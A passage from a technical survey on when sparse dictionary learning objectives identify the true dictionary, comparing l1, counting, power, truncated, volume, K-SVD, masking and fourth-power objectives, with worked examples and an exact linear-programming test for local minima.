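The residual condition gave a milder result. Dorrell computed the smallest λ that would make the residuals acceptable and divided it by the λ used in training, so a ratio above 1 is a violation. The ratio was 0.19 to 0.35 on OpenWebText, C4 and Wikipedia in all three languages, and 0.45 to 0.81 on the Pile. On code it was 1.0 to 1.9, with the clearest violations in the smallest autoencoder (768 latents). He also checked how near the autoencoder was to an optimum, where the residual's inner product with an active atom equals λ. The median inner product was 2.38, and the training settings gave a λ of 2.32.

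Testing the full convex hull condition would require considering all latents together, but Dorrell tested only some sets. He took the 25 latents closest to a pairwise violation and tested each against up to 100 other close latents. No set failed on the English web and encyclopedia text or on German and French, but 2 of the 25 latents failed on code and 3 on Python code alone. In one failing set, the target latent fired on nearly every indentation space and the others fired at different depths of indentation, so the set violated the condition even though no pair did. Larger sets, or sets around other latents, might also fail on the training distribution.

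The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. A dictionary can meet them and still not be a local minimum for the data, because the pairwise and joint tests cover only moves that recombine existing features. Dorrell suggests using the conditions to check, with little compute, whether a dictionary trained on one dataset still suits another.

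## Do penalties closer to counting nonzeros succeed where l1 fails?

The l1 norm grows with the size of the coefficients, which is why the diagonal basis gives a lower l1 penalty than the true one in the counterexample of Wang and colleagues. The number of nonzero coefficients, usually called the l0 norm, does not depend on their size.

In the counterexample, the true basis has the lowest l0 count, with an average of 1.34 nonzero coefficients per sample. A basis that keeps one true atom averages 1.56. The diagonal basis averages 1.78, as does every other basis that contains neither true atom, because each coefficient in such a basis mixes both true coefficients and is zero only when both are zero.

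The argument extends to any number of atoms. Suppose each atom is active independently with probability p < 1. In another basis, each coefficient is a fixed linear combination of the true coefficients. If it combines m of them, and they never cancel exactly, it is nonzero with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m, which equals p for m = 1 and is larger for m > 1. The expected number of nonzeros is therefore at least Kp, and only copies of D* reach this bound. So D* is the global minimum of the expected count, however much the atoms overlap and however their amplitudes are correlated.

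Exact cancellation can break this, as with two orthogonal atoms whose amplitudes are ±1. The diagonal basis then needs one coefficient for samples with both atoms on and two for samples with only one on, an average of 4p − 3p². The true basis averages 2p, which is lower only for p below 2/3. The corresponding limit for l1 was 0.59.

### Counting doesn't undo a strict hierarchy

In the labrador example, where the child appears only with its parent, the absorbed dictionary also has a lower l0 count than the true dictionary, 0.20 per sample against 0.25. This is a 20 percent reduction, compared with about 12 percent for the l1 norm.

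Fixed amplitudes make absorption look especially good, because a single atom can fit every joint sample. If the two amplitudes vary independently and continuously, joint samples need two coefficients in either dictionary, and both dictionaries average 0.25 nonzeros. The true dictionary still does not score better than the alternatives, because replacing the child atom with any mixture of child and parent adds no nonzero coefficients. The parent's coefficient has to compensate only in samples where the child is on, and the parent is already on in all of those. The pattern of zeros therefore contains no information about the child's direction. Requiring non-negative codes can exclude tilts towards the parent, since some samples would then need a negative parent coefficient, but tilts away from it remain tied with the true dictionary.

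In a partial hierarchy, by contrast, counting nonzeros can favor the true dictionary where l1 does not. Let h again be the share of the child's samples in which the parent is also on. If all amplitudes equal 1, a sample containing the child needs on average 1 + h coefficients with the true atoms and 2 − h with the absorbed ones, so the true dictionary has the lower count only when h is below 1/2. With orthogonal atoms, l1 has the same threshold. If amplitudes vary continuously, a joint sample needs two coefficients with either dictionary, while a child alone needs one with the true atoms and two with the absorbed ones, so the true dictionary has the lower count for every h below 1. The l1 threshold doesn't depend on whether the amplitudes vary, so l1 still fails at h = 0.95.

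Counting nonzeros also solves part of the problem with a spare atom. A duplicate of d₁ lowers the l1 penalty as soon as it tilts towards d₂, but if amplitudes vary continuously, it lowers the l0 count only for samples that lie exactly along it. With fixed amplitudes, an atom along d₁ + d₂ still halves the count for every sample equal to d₁ + d₂. A dictionary with one atom per sample also still gives the lowest count, so the l0 norm cannot determine the right number of atoms either.

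### How many samples determine the basis?

These comparisons assume unlimited data. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) proved a finite-sample version in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*. In their model, each coefficient is nonzero independently with probability p, and the nonzero values come from a symmetric distribution with light tails. For constants c, C and C′ that the paper leaves unspecified, let p lie between 1/K and 1/C, and let N exceed C K log K. Then, except with probability at most C′K exp(−cpN), every basis at least as sparse as D* is a copy of D*. They measure sparsity by the number of samples that use the most-used atom, not by the total number of nonzeros.

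The proof counts the nonzeros in each row of the coefficient matrix, which has one row per atom. When the dictionary is a basis, every row of an alternative coefficient matrix is a linear combination of the true rows. A true row has about pN nonzeros, and with high probability none has more than (10/9)pN. At least one of two true rows is nonzero in about (2p − p²)N samples, and Spielman and colleagues show that with high probability every combination of two or more true rows has more than (11/9)pN nonzeros, so the sparsest rows are the true ones. The argument allows coefficients of ±1, because random signs make a combination cancel in at most half of the samples where two or more of its terms are active.

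When p is about 1/K, no method could recover the dictionary from many fewer samples. Each atom must appear at least once, and seeing all K atoms takes about (log K)/p samples, or about K log K.

Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, ask when D* is the only basis in which every sample has at most s < K nonzero coefficients, without making assumptions about probabilities. Their geometric proof uses K hyperplanes, each spanned by all the atoms but one. A sample lies on the hyperplane that leaves out atom k exactly when α_k = 0. The hyperplanes determine the atoms, since each atom lies where the K − 1 hyperplanes that contain it intersect.

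Suppose n samples lie on one true hyperplane and any K − 1 of them are linearly independent. If a competing basis lacks this hyperplane, each of its own K hyperplanes can contain at most K − 2 of the n samples. But each sample has at least K − s zeros in the competing basis too, so it must lie on at least K − s of its hyperplanes. Counting both ways gives n(K − s) ≤ K(K − 2). If n is larger than that allows, every valid basis contains the hyperplane. Hence their Theorem 1: the basis is unique if every hyperplane contains at least

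⌊K(K − 2)/(K − s)⌋ + 1

such samples. One sample can count for several hyperplanes, so the total can be as small as order K³/(K − s)². For K = 100 and s = 10 that is 109 samples per hyperplane and, if they are ideally placed, about 122 in all. An older condition required a number of samples proportional to (s + 1) times the number of ways to choose s atoms, about 190 trillion here.

The bound is close to the best possible when each sample has only one zero coefficient (s = K − 1). For this case, Cohen and Gillis construct K³ − 2K² samples, or 980,000 when K = 100, that fit two different bases equally well. They do this by placing the samples where the hyperplanes of the two bases intersect. Their sharper Theorem 2, which identifies the hyperplanes one after another, shows that adding one more point to one hyperplane makes the basis unique. Randomly drawn samples would practically never fall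 into such a construction, which is why the probabilistic theorem needs so many fewer samples.

A strict hierarchy violates the condition at any sample size, because every sample with the parent off also has the child off. The samples on the hyperplane without the parent therefore span at most K − 2 dimensions, so no K − 1 of them are linearly independent.

Both theorems require noiseless data and a dictionary no larger than a basis. Cohen and Gillis point out that with an overcomplete dictionary, the number of relevant hyperplanes grows combinatorially and the codes may not be unique.

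### Why the count gives descent nothing to follow

In a finite sample, D* is a local minimum of the l0 count, but so is every other basis. Nonzero coefficients stay nonzero when the atoms move by a small enough amount, so such a move can add nonzeros but never remove any. In the counterexample, the expected count is 1.78 for every pair of directions that includes neither true atom, and it drops only when an atom lies exactly on a true one. It therefore can't be used to tell which way to rotate the atoms.

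Searching through combinations of samples instead is infeasible beyond tiny problems. Cohen and Gillis describe a procedure that picks as many samples as their bound requires and checks whether they lie on a common hyperplane. For K = 10 and s = 3, it tests groups of 12 samples, and 200 samples contain about 6 × 10¹⁸ such groups.

Spielman and colleagues used l1 for this reason, but in a different problem from the l1 criterion. They look for one row of the coefficient matrix at a time. For any vector w, the numbers ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ form a combination of the true rows. Spielman and colleagues minimize Σ|⟨w, xᵢ⟩| subject to ⟨w, r⟩ = 1, where r is a data point or the sum of two data points. This is a linear program, so it has no bad local minima. A greedy step then keeps the sparsest independent rows. With order K² log² K samples, the method provably recovers D* when up to order √K atoms are on per sample.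 Above order √(K log K) it fails, because a dense mixture of many rows then has a smaller l1 norm than any single row. The l0 theorem allows a fixed fraction of the K atoms to be on, so the l1 relaxation misses many bases that the zeros determine.

### Powers between zero and one

Penalties between the two extremes keep some slope while depending less on amplitude. One family adds up |α|^q with q between 0 and 1, where q = 1 is the l1 norm and q near 0 approaches the count. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using $L^p$ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, study it in factor analysis, where psychologists explain answers to many questions by a few hidden traits. The mathematics is that of a basis with unit-length atoms. Each question is a data point, its loadings on the traits are the coefficients, and a rotation matrix is the dictionary. (They call the exponent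 p, which here denotes the activation probability.)

They give an example with two orthogonal atoms and seven points, whose coefficients are (1.20, 0), (0, 0.27), (0.15, 0), (0, 1.04), (0.25, 0.15), (1.05, 1.29) and (0.18, 0.11). The true atoms minimize the penalty for q = 0.5 but not for q = 1. The two-atom condition explains the l1 failure, because the first atom's coefficients add up to 1.48 over the three points with both atoms on and to 1.35 over the two points where it is on alone. Turning the first atom slightly towards the second lowers the l1 penalty in proportion to the first sum and raises it in proportion to the second. The penalty therefore falls overall, so the true dictionary D* is not even a local minimum for q = 1.

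Liu and colleagues prove that the estimated atoms converge to the true ones as data accumulate, but they assume that the true coefficients uniquely minimize the penalty. They verify this assumption only for points that use at most one atom each. Beyond that case, they argue that a smaller q makes the assumption more likely to hold, since the slope of |α|^q becomes infinite at zero.

That infinite slope gives a simple condition for a local minimum. If the atoms move by a small amount t, the coefficients that were already nonzero change the cost by an amount proportional to t, but each coefficient that leaves zero adds an amount proportional to |t|^q, which is far larger when t is small. So for any q below 1, a basis is a strict local minimum if, for every k, no fixed nontrivial combination of the other atoms' coefficients is zero in all the samples where atom k is off. This condition doesn't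 depend on the coherence or the number of active atoms, as long as each atom is off in enough samples.

In a strict hierarchy this condition fails. With amplitudes of 1, tilting the child atom by ε towards the parent changes the expected cost to

0.15 + 0.05 · ((1 + ε²)^(q/2) + (1 − ε)^q)

which falls from ε = 0 for every q above zero. The true dictionary is not a local minimum for any of these penalties.

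If the child sometimes appears alone, D* is a local minimum, but perhaps not a useful one. For h = 0.95 and q = 0.5, the objective rises only until the child atom has tilted by about 0.16 degrees, and beyond 0.6 degrees it is lower than at D*. A descent method would therefore have to start almost exactly at D* to stay there.

Wrong bases can also satisfy the condition. In the plane, any two atoms that each point at a data point satisfy it, so each such pair is a strict local minimum. A batch of 2,000 samples from the counterexample has about 900 distinct directions, and so about 400,000 local minima. Most of them are very narrow because a single sample creates the kink. Their width shrinks like N^(−1/(1−q)) with the number of samples N, or 1/N² for q = 0.5. The kink at D* comes from a fixed share of the samples, so its width does not shrink.

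Liu and colleagues handle the kinks by minimizing a smoothed penalty, (α² + ε²)^(q/2) with a small ε. Their algorithm replaces this penalty with a weighted sum of squares, where each coefficient's weight is 1/(α² + ε²)^(1−q/2), computed from its current value. It then takes one gradient step, rescales the atoms to unit length and recomputes the weights. Coefficients near zero get large weights, which push them closer to zero, while large coefficients shrink little. Under regularity conditions, the limit points are stationary points of the smoothed penalty, which need not be global minima. In most of their simulations and real data, l1 gave results similar to those of smaller exponents, so they recommend starting with l1 and using q around 0.5 as a check.

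Small exponents also make the penalty more sensitive to noise when the codes must reproduce the data exactly. Suppose 10 coefficients have size 1 and noise turns 90 zeros into coefficients of size 0.01. The large coefficients contribute 10 to the penalty for any exponent, while the noise adds 0.9 under l1, 9 for q = 0.5, and 90 under l0.

### Truncated l1

Another compromise is the penalty min(|α|, τ), which equals the l1 penalty up to a threshold τ and stays constant beyond it. Dividing by τ and letting τ go to zero gives the number of nonzeros.

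The table compares the expected cost of the two bases in the counterexample, where the amplitudes have a standard deviation of about 10.

| Penalty | True basis | Diagonal basis |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 10.75 | 10.59 |
| Truncated l1, τ = 5 | 5.40 | 5.67 |
| Power, q = 0.5 | 3.49 | 3.77 |
| Nonzero count | 1.34 | 1.78 |

With an lq penalty, the true basis has the lower objective value when q is below about 0.87, so a modest change to the l1 norm is enough here.

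Truncation also relaxes the local condition. A coefficient above τ contributes no slope, while a coefficient that leaves zero costs as much as before. For two atoms the condition becomes

|E[α_j sign α_k, where |α_k| < τ] − μ E[|α_j|, where |α_j| < τ]| < E[|α_j|, where α_k = 0]

For Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients this reduces to

μ(1 − exp(−τ²/2)) < 1 − p

With τ = 0.5, the factor in front is about 0.12. At p = 0.9, the l1 norm tolerates an inner product of only 0.1 between the atoms, while the truncated norm tolerates 0.85.

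The penalty still fails under a strict hierarchy. With amplitudes of 1 and τ = 0.5, the objective stays constant as the child atom tilts towards the parent, until the parent's coefficient in joint samples drops below 0.5. The objective then decreases, reaching 0.100 at the absorbed dictionary, compared with 0.125 at the true one.

Wang and colleagues use truncation in an algorithm for bases, DL-BCD (dictionary learning by block coordinate descent). They introduced it because l1 minimization sometimes gave poor results even with little noise, which they attribute to the l1 norm's heavy penalty on large coefficients. The algorithm changes the codes and the dictionary together, repeating the following steps for each atom j in turn:

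1. Compute the coefficients β = D⁻¹x of every sample, and the inner product m_h of atom j with every other atom h.
2. Replace the coefficient β_j by β_j + Σ w_h β_h, where the weights w_h are the unknowns. To keep the data unchanged, each other atom d_h must become d_h − w_h d_j.
3. Restore the unit length of these atoms by multiplying their coefficients by √((w_h − m_h)² + 1 − m_h²).
4. Choose the weights that minimize the l1 norm of the new coefficients, leaving out every coefficient whose current size is above τ.

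Step 4 is a strongly convex problem with K − 1 unknowns, which a standard method solves quickly. Wang and colleagues prove that the truncated l1 cost never rises from one pass over the atoms to the next. Leaving out large coefficients amounts to counting each one as τ, the most it can contribute to the truncated cost. The quantity that step 4 minimizes therefore equals the truncated cost before the step and is at least as large after it, so any decrease in that quantity lowers the truncated cost by at least as much. The algorithm may still not reach D*, because truncation makes the cost less convex and can create further local minima.

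The experiments compared DL-BCD with K-SVD, the l1-based package SPAMS, the linear programs of Spielman and colleagues, and EM-BiG-AMP, which is based on approximate Bayesian inference. The random bases had K atoms, with K from 2 to 20, and the coefficients followed the s-sparse Gaussian model with s from 2 to K. Each data set had 100K samples with noise at about 1 percent of the signal. Each setting was run 100 times, and a run counted as a success if the squared error in the dictionary was below 1 percent. DL-BCD with τ = 0.5 recovered the dictionary over the widest range of settings, followed by EM-BiG-AMP. At K = 20 and s = 10, DL-BCD took about as long as K-SVD, and SPAMS was the fastest.

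Wang and colleagues chose τ by hand, and the right value depends on the scale of the coefficients, which is unknown in real data. The coefficients in their simulations were also independent given the support, so the comparison doesn't test the correlated amplitudes of their own counterexample or any hierarchy.

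## Which objectives other than sparsity penalties identify the dictionary?

Changing the penalty on the coefficients can make the true dictionary the optimum, as can keeping the l1 norm and changing the rule that fixes the length of the atoms. Other objectives have no penalty and measure how well a few atoms fit the data, how well they predict hidden parts of the data, or how far the data depart from a Gaussian along a single direction.

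### Minimizing the volume of the dictionary

Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, let the atoms have any length and limit the coefficients instead. With A the matrix of codes, they solve

minimize |det D| subject to X = DA and ‖row k of A‖₁ ≤ 1 for every atom k

The determinant is the volume of the box that the atoms span, which shrinks when atoms get shorter or closer in angle. The l1 criterion lacks the angle effect, so it tends to push overlapping atoms apart. The objective is also another form of the Laplace likelihood, because choosing the best length for each atom in that likelihood leaves only the volume to minimize.

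To see why D* is optimal, scale the true codes A* so that every row has l1 norm 1. For a basis, any other exact factorization has codes WA* and dictionary D*W⁻¹ for some invertible matrix W, and its volume is |det D*| / |det W|. A competitor therefore wins only if |det W| exceeds 1. By Hadamard's inequality, |det W| is at most the product of the lengths of W's rows. It is enough, then, that no admissible row is longer than 1:

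‖wᵀA*‖₁ ≥ ‖w‖₂ for every w, with equality only if w has a single nonzero entry

The condition concerns the same kind of polytope as the hypercube test for a local minimum, but this one is built from all N code vectors and lies inside the cube [−1, 1]^K. The condition holds when the polytope contains the unit ball and its boundary meets the ball only at the 2K points where the ball touches the cube. Hu and Huang call such codes sufficiently scattered.

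The guarantee is global because W can be any invertible matrix, not just one near the identity. The only property of D* that the argument uses is invertibility, so the coherence of D* doesn't matter.

The condition can be checked directly for Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients and unlimited data. Let b_j be 1 when atom j is on and 0 otherwise, and let w be a unit vector. Given the b_j, Σ w_j α_j is Gaussian with variance Σ w_j² b_j, so averaging over the b_j gives a mean absolute value of √(2/π) · E√(Σ w_j² b_j). The sum under the root lies between 0 and 1, so its root is at least as large as the sum, whose mean is p. A single coefficient has mean absolute value p√(2/π), which gives the inequality. Equality requires Σ w_j² b_j to always be 0 or 1, which happens only when w has a single nonzero entry. D* is therefore the global optimum for every p below 1.

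This also implies that D* is the global minimum of the ordinary l1 criterion when D* is orthonormal and the coefficients are Bernoulli-Gaussian. A basis of unit atoms has volume at most 1, so the product of the l1 norms of its coefficient rows is at least as large as for D*. The rows of A* have equal norms, and for a given product of norms, the sum is smallest when the norms are equal.

For N samples, Hu and Huang state that identification fails with probability at most

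4 exp(K log K − N p(1 − p))

The formula's constant makes it underestimate the failure probability when coefficients are dense. For K = 20, p = 0.9 and N = 1,000, the formula gives a failure probability below one in a trillion, but D* almost never passes even the local test. Multiplying the data by an invertible matrix multiplies every volume by the same factor, so the local test is the same for any basis as for orthonormal atoms. It requires the vector v_k to lie inside its polytope. Here v_k has a length of about 124, but the polytope extends only about 76 in that direction.

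Their experiments used sparser codes. With K = 20, p = 0.5 and N = 1,000, their algorithm reached the true optimum in all 100 random trials, usually within about 1,000 iterations. No theorem guarantees this, because the problem is non-convex and the algorithm may stop at another stationary point. Checking the scattering condition for a given set of codes is NP-hard in general.

The volume objective doesn't help with dependent coefficients. In the labrador example, absorption lowers the parent's average coefficient from 0.20 to 0.15 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the absorbed dictionary has 25 percent less volume than the true one. In Wang and colleagues' counterexample, the diagonal basis scores about 3 percent better than the true basis. Both examples violate the scattering condition. The objective also assumes noiseless data.

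Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, restate the theorem and extend it to dynamical systems in which the state vector changes at each step by a fixed linear rule plus a sparse input. The observer sees only the states. If the rule were known, subtracting its prediction would leave an ordinary dictionary learning problem. They prove that minimizing the volume recovers the rule, the input directions and the inputs together, under a stricter scattering condition that also involves the states.

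### The volume of an overcomplete dictionary

Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, propose a version for K > d. Writing r_k for the l1 norm of row k of A, their objective simplifies to

½ log det(DDᵀ) + √d · √(Σ r_k²) subject to X = DA

The paper proves that every global optimum is a copy of D* if the polytope of weighted sums contains a certain set larger than the unit ball. It also states that random s-sparse Gaussian codes with s < d meet this condition once N is of order (K²/d) log(K²/d).

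The condition is much stricter than that, because the required set includes the points (1, 1, 0, …, 0) and (1, −1, 0, …, 0), and the same points for every other pair of atoms. Since each row has l1 norm 1, a weighted sum can reach 1 in its first entry only if the weight of every sample that uses atom 1 equals the sign of α₁. The same holds for atom 2, with the opposite sign when the second entry is −1. A sample that uses both atoms with equal signs therefore rules out (1, −1, 0, …, 0), and one with opposite signs rules out (1, 1, 0, …, 0). So the theorem applies only if no two atoms are ever used in the same sample, and in that case D* is already the global minimum of the plain l1 criterion.

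The objective may still work better than its theory suggests. In a test with d = 10, K = 20, s = 5 and only 200 samples, Sun and Huang report squared errors of about 10⁻⁸ over several runs. They give no convergence guarantee for the algorithm.

### Fitting the data with a few atoms

K-SVD, one of the most widely used dictionary learning algorithms, fixes the number of atoms per sample and minimizes the squared error. Schnass (2013), in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, rewrites this objective as

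maximize over D the average of max ‖P_S x‖² over all sets S of s atoms

where P_S projects onto the span of the atoms in S. If every sample uses at most s true atoms, the error at D* is zero and D* is trivially a global optimum. The harder case is data that are only approximately sparse.

Schnass first gives an example where D* is not a local maximum. The atoms are orthonormal, each sample has two coefficients of ±1, and the fit may use only one atom. Tilting d₁ by ε towards d₂ raises the best squared response from 1 to about 1 + 2ε for samples equal to ±(d₁ + d₂). Every other sample that uses d₁ also contains another atom that still gives 1, so its best squared response does not fall.

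The dictionary can be identified if the coefficients decay. Schnass assigns a fixed list of coefficient sizes c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … ≥ c_K to the atoms at random, with random signs. Her condition is that, for every assignment and choice of signs, the s atoms with the largest coefficients form the best set by a fixed margin. With orthonormal atoms and s = 1, this means c₁ > c₂.

Under this condition, D* is exactly a local optimum of the population objective, provided it is a tight frame, meaning that DDᵀ is a multiple of the identity. The case s = 1 shows why. Suppose atom k moves to a unit vector u. Among the samples whose largest coefficient is on atom k, its mean squared response is

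(c₁² − c̄²) ⟨u, d_k⟩² + c̄² ‖D*ᵀu‖²

where c̄² is the average square of the other coefficients. In a tight frame, ‖D*ᵀu‖² is the same for every u, so u = d_k is best. Otherwise the second term pulls the atom towards directions where many atoms crowd together.

Schnass proves that the squared error over N samples has a local minimum within a distance of order K·N^(−1/4) of D*, once N / log N is of order K³d. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many samples. The guarantee covers the objective but not K-SVD, which usually chooses the atoms for each sample with a greedy method that may miss the best set.

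The margin has to hold for the worst combination of signs, although such combinations are rare. In *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2015), Schnass avoids this restriction with a simpler objective, response maximization:

maximize over D the average of max Σ |⟨d_k, x⟩| over sets of s atoms, summing over the atoms in the set

Suppose the maximum picks the truly active atoms, and each inner product has the sign of its coefficient. If atom k moves to u, its average response is E|α_k| · ⟨u, d_k⟩, because the other coefficients have random signs and their contributions average to zero. This is largest at u = d_k, even if the dictionary isn't a tight frame.

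The selection goes wrong only when the overlaps with other active atoms add up. With s active coefficients of ±1, these overlaps contribute at most sμ to an inactive atom's response, and typically no more than √s μ. For μ = 0.05 and s = 10, these values are 0.5 and 0.16. Keeping the typical value below 1 allows s up to order 1/μ², the order Wu and Yu cite from this result. Recovery is only approximate because the few samples with a wrong selection pull the atoms slightly away from D*.

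Both results depend on random signs, so they don't cover non-negative codes. The K-SVD objective also fails to identify the true dictionary under a strict hierarchy. In the labrador example with s = 1, the absorbed dictionary fits every sample perfectly, while the true one can't fully reconstruct any sample that contains both features.

### Predicting hidden coordinates

With a spare atom, the l1 penalty can be lower for a wrong dictionary than for one that contains the true dictionary D*, even without noise. The K-SVD objective avoids this if the sparsity level s is set correctly, because any dictionary that contains D* fits noiseless data perfectly. *Hiding Data Helps* (Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how noise changes this.

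In their model, each sample is D*α + ε, where α has at most s nonzero entries and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate. D* must nearly preserve the length of all 2s-sparse vectors. By their Theorem 3.2, some dictionary D with more atoms than D* has an expected squared error lower than that of D* by an amount of order sσ². The average squared distance from a true atom to the nearest atom of D, allowing for sign flips, is at least of order σ². This holds even with unlimited data, an exact search over all sets of s atoms, and a stronger signal.

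The atoms of D form a fine grid over all combinations of two true atoms, so a code with s of these atoms can approximate any combination of 2s true atoms. The signal needs only s of the true atoms, and the other s can fit noise. Each additional direction reduces the squared error by about σ², for a total reduction of order sσ².

For codes of bounded length, the grid needs on the order of K²d atoms, which is 500,000 for K = 100 and d = 50, ignoring constants. The theorem compares a dictionary of that size with D*, which has only K atoms. A dictionary containing both the grid and D* would fit at least as well as the grid alone. The theorem therefore shows that reconstruction error gives no reason to keep the true atoms, but it does not show that every optimal dictionary lacks them.

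Chidambaram and colleagues repair the objective by hiding part of each sample. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Split the d coordinates into a visible set M and a hidden set.
2. Compute an s-sparse code from the visible coordinates alone, using only those rows of D. They use orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that keeps adding the atom most correlated with what remains unexplained.
3. Multiply the code by the full dictionary and measure the squared error on the hidden coordinates.

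Since the noise is independent across coordinates, the code contains no information about the hidden noise. The expected error is therefore the error in predicting the hidden part of the signal, plus σ² for each hidden coordinate regardless of the dictionary. Fitting the visible noise no longer lowers the loss, and usually raises it because the wrong code predicts the hidden signal less accurately.

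For a large class of coefficient distributions, recovering D* provably becomes optimal under the masking objective as the signal grows relative to the noise. In experiments, training with masking recovered the true atoms better than the standard objective in every setting tested, and the advantage grew with the number of spare atoms.

Masking works only if the visible coordinates reveal which atoms are active. If every atom is a single coordinate and the coefficients are independent, the visible part carries no information about the hidden part, and the objective cannot distinguish D* from many other dictionaries. If the noise is correlated across coordinates, fitting it would again lower the loss. Masking also requires choosing s. It doesn't undo absorption either, because the absorbed atoms span the same plane as the true ones and predict the hidden coordinates just as well.

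### Finding one atom at a time

All these objectives score a whole dictionary. Sun and colleagues instead search for a single unit vector q. As in the linear programs of Spielman and colleagues, the numbers ⟨q, x⟩ mix the true coefficients and are sparsest when only one is left. The method therefore minimizes

the average of h(⟨q, x̂ᵢ⟩) over the samples, subject to ‖q‖ = 1

Here x̂ᵢ is the data point after a linear preprocessing step that makes the atoms of any basis nearly orthonormal. The function h(z) = η log cosh(z/η) is smooth and approaches |z| as η goes to zero. After finding one atom, the method removes its direction from the problem and searches for the next.

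With unlimited data, orthonormal atoms and h(z) = |z|, the only local minima are the true atoms and their negatives. For Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients, the objective is √(2/π) · E√(Σ q_j² b_j), where q_j = ⟨q, d_j⟩. It is strictly concave in the squares q_j², which are non-negative and add up to 1. A strictly concave function cannot have a local minimum between two admissible points, so every minimum lies at a corner, where one square is 1 and the rest are 0. Each corner is a local minimum because moving away from it turns zeros into nonzero values. The result holds for every p below 1.

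Sun and colleagues prove the harder version, with finitely many samples and a smooth h, for p below 1/3. With high probability, the objective has no spurious local minima and curves downwards in some direction at every saddle point, so an algorithm can escape. Their algorithm therefore recovers the basis from any starting point in polynomial time. For K = 1,000, it allows up to about 333 active atoms per sample, compared with about 32 for the linear programs, whose limit is of order √K. The required number of samples is polynomial in K and grows as D* gets closer to being singular.

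A related objective replaces the absolute value with the fourth power and maximizes it. Yuexiang Zhai and co-authors (2020) do this for all atoms at once, in *Complete Dictionary Learning via l4-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*. For a single unit vector, orthonormal atoms, and independent coefficients with mean zero and variance v, the expected value is

E⟨q, x⟩⁴ = 3v² + (E[α⁴] − 3v²) · Σ q_j⁴

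The bracket is zero for a Gaussian and positive for distributions with heavier tails. It equals 3p(1 − p) for Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients. When it is positive, the local maxima are exactly the true atoms and their negatives, by the same argument about corners with the signs reversed.

No coefficient needs to be exactly zero, so Laplace coefficients also work. Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions changes only the constant term, so the maxima don't move. But the maximum is smooth, so a finite sample shifts it slightly even without noise, whereas a sharp l1 minimum stays exactly at D*. Fourth powers also magnify outliers, since a value ten times as large counts 10,000 times as much.

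Both single-atom objectives depend heavily on independence. In the counterexample of Wang and colleagues, the fourth-power objective is larger at the diagonals than at the true atoms once the activation probability exceeds about 0.34, and the true atoms are then not local maxima. The corresponding threshold for l1 is 0.65.

### The objectives compared

The table lists the conditions for each objective, with the l1 criterion for comparison.

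| Objective | Guarantee for D* | Dictionary | Noise allowed | Independence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 criterion | Local, exact | Basis, or overcomplete with sparser codes | No | No for a basis, but dependence can move the minimum |
| Volume, Hu and Huang | Global | Basis | No | Not if the codes are scattered; yes for the sample bound |
| Volume plus l1, Sun and Huang | Global, but only if no two atoms are on together | Overcomplete | No | No |
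| K-SVD objective, Schnass | Local, exact with unlimited noiseless data | Tight frame, including overcomplete | Yes | Random signs and random assignment of sizes |
| Response maximization | Local, approximate | Overcomplete | Yes | Random signs |
| Masking, Chidambaram and colleagues | Global, as the signal grows | Overcomplete, with spare atoms | Yes | Noise independent across coordinates |
| One atom on the sphere, Sun and colleagues | Every local minimum is a true atom | Basis | No | Yes |
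| Fourth power | Every local maximum is a true atom, with unlimited data | Orthonormal, or a basis after preprocessing | Gaussian, for orthonormal atoms | Yes |

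## How can one test whether a given dictionary is a local minimum?

The theorems so far describe typical data from a model. For an actual data set, linear programming can determine exactly whether a candidate basis is a local minimum of the l1 criterion.

### An exact test for a basis

Take N samples and a basis D with unit-length atoms, which need not be the reference dictionary. The hypercube condition of Gribonval and Schnass turns into the following procedure:

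1. Compute the codes αᵢ = D⁻¹xᵢ, and set to zero any entry that differs from zero only by rounding error.
2. For each atom k, compute the vector u_k, whose entry for atom j is Σ α_j sign(α_k) − ⟨d_j, d_k⟩ Σ |α_j|.
3. Take the samples in which α_k is zero, drop α_k from their codes, and use what remains as the columns of Ā_k.
4. Find weights c, one per column, that satisfy Ā_k c = u_k and whose largest absolute value v is as small as possible. This is a linear program: minimize v subject to Ā_k c = u_k and −v ≤ c_i ≤ v.
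5. Compare the largest v over all k with 1.

If the largest v is below 1 and every Ā_k has rank K − 1, D is a strict local minimum. If any v is above 1, D is not a local minimum. If the largest v is exactly 1, the test is inconclusive. When some Ā_k has a lower rank, some mixture of atoms leaves every zero coefficient at zero. In that case, if the program has no solution, D is not a local minimum. If the program has a solution, the l1 norm does not change to first order along that mixture, and the test is again inconclusive.

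With two atoms, Ā_k has a single row and v is |u_k| divided by Σ |α_j| over the samples that don't use atom k. The example here has two atoms with inner product 0.5 and two data sets of five samples each. Data set A has the codes (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Data set B has (1, 0), (0, 1) and three copies of (1, −1). The table shows the calculation for atom 1, and the numbers for atom 2 are the same by symmetry.

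| Quantity | Data set A | Data set B |
|---|---|---|
| Σ α₂ sign(α₁) | 1 | −3 |
| Σ \|α₂\| | 3 | 4 |
| u₁ | 1 − 0.5 · 3 = −0.5 | −3 − 0.5 · 4 = −5 |
| α₂ where atom 1 is off | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Best weights c | −0.25 and −0.25 | −5 |
| v | 0.25 | 5 |

The dictionary is a strict local minimum for A but not for B. In B, three samples lie at d₁ − d₂, a direction that neither atom covers, and turning an atom towards that direction raises the l1 norm of only one sample. Subtracting a small multiple t of one atom from the other, then rescaling to length one, lowers the total l1 norm from 8 to about 8 − 4t. Replacing d₂ by d₁ − d₂, which also has length one, lowers it to 6.

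With more atoms one needs a solver, which usually also returns the dual solution, a vector z with one entry for each of the other atoms. If v is above 1, mixing a little of atom k into the other atoms in the proportions z, with the right sign, lowers the l1 norm.

### What a pass means

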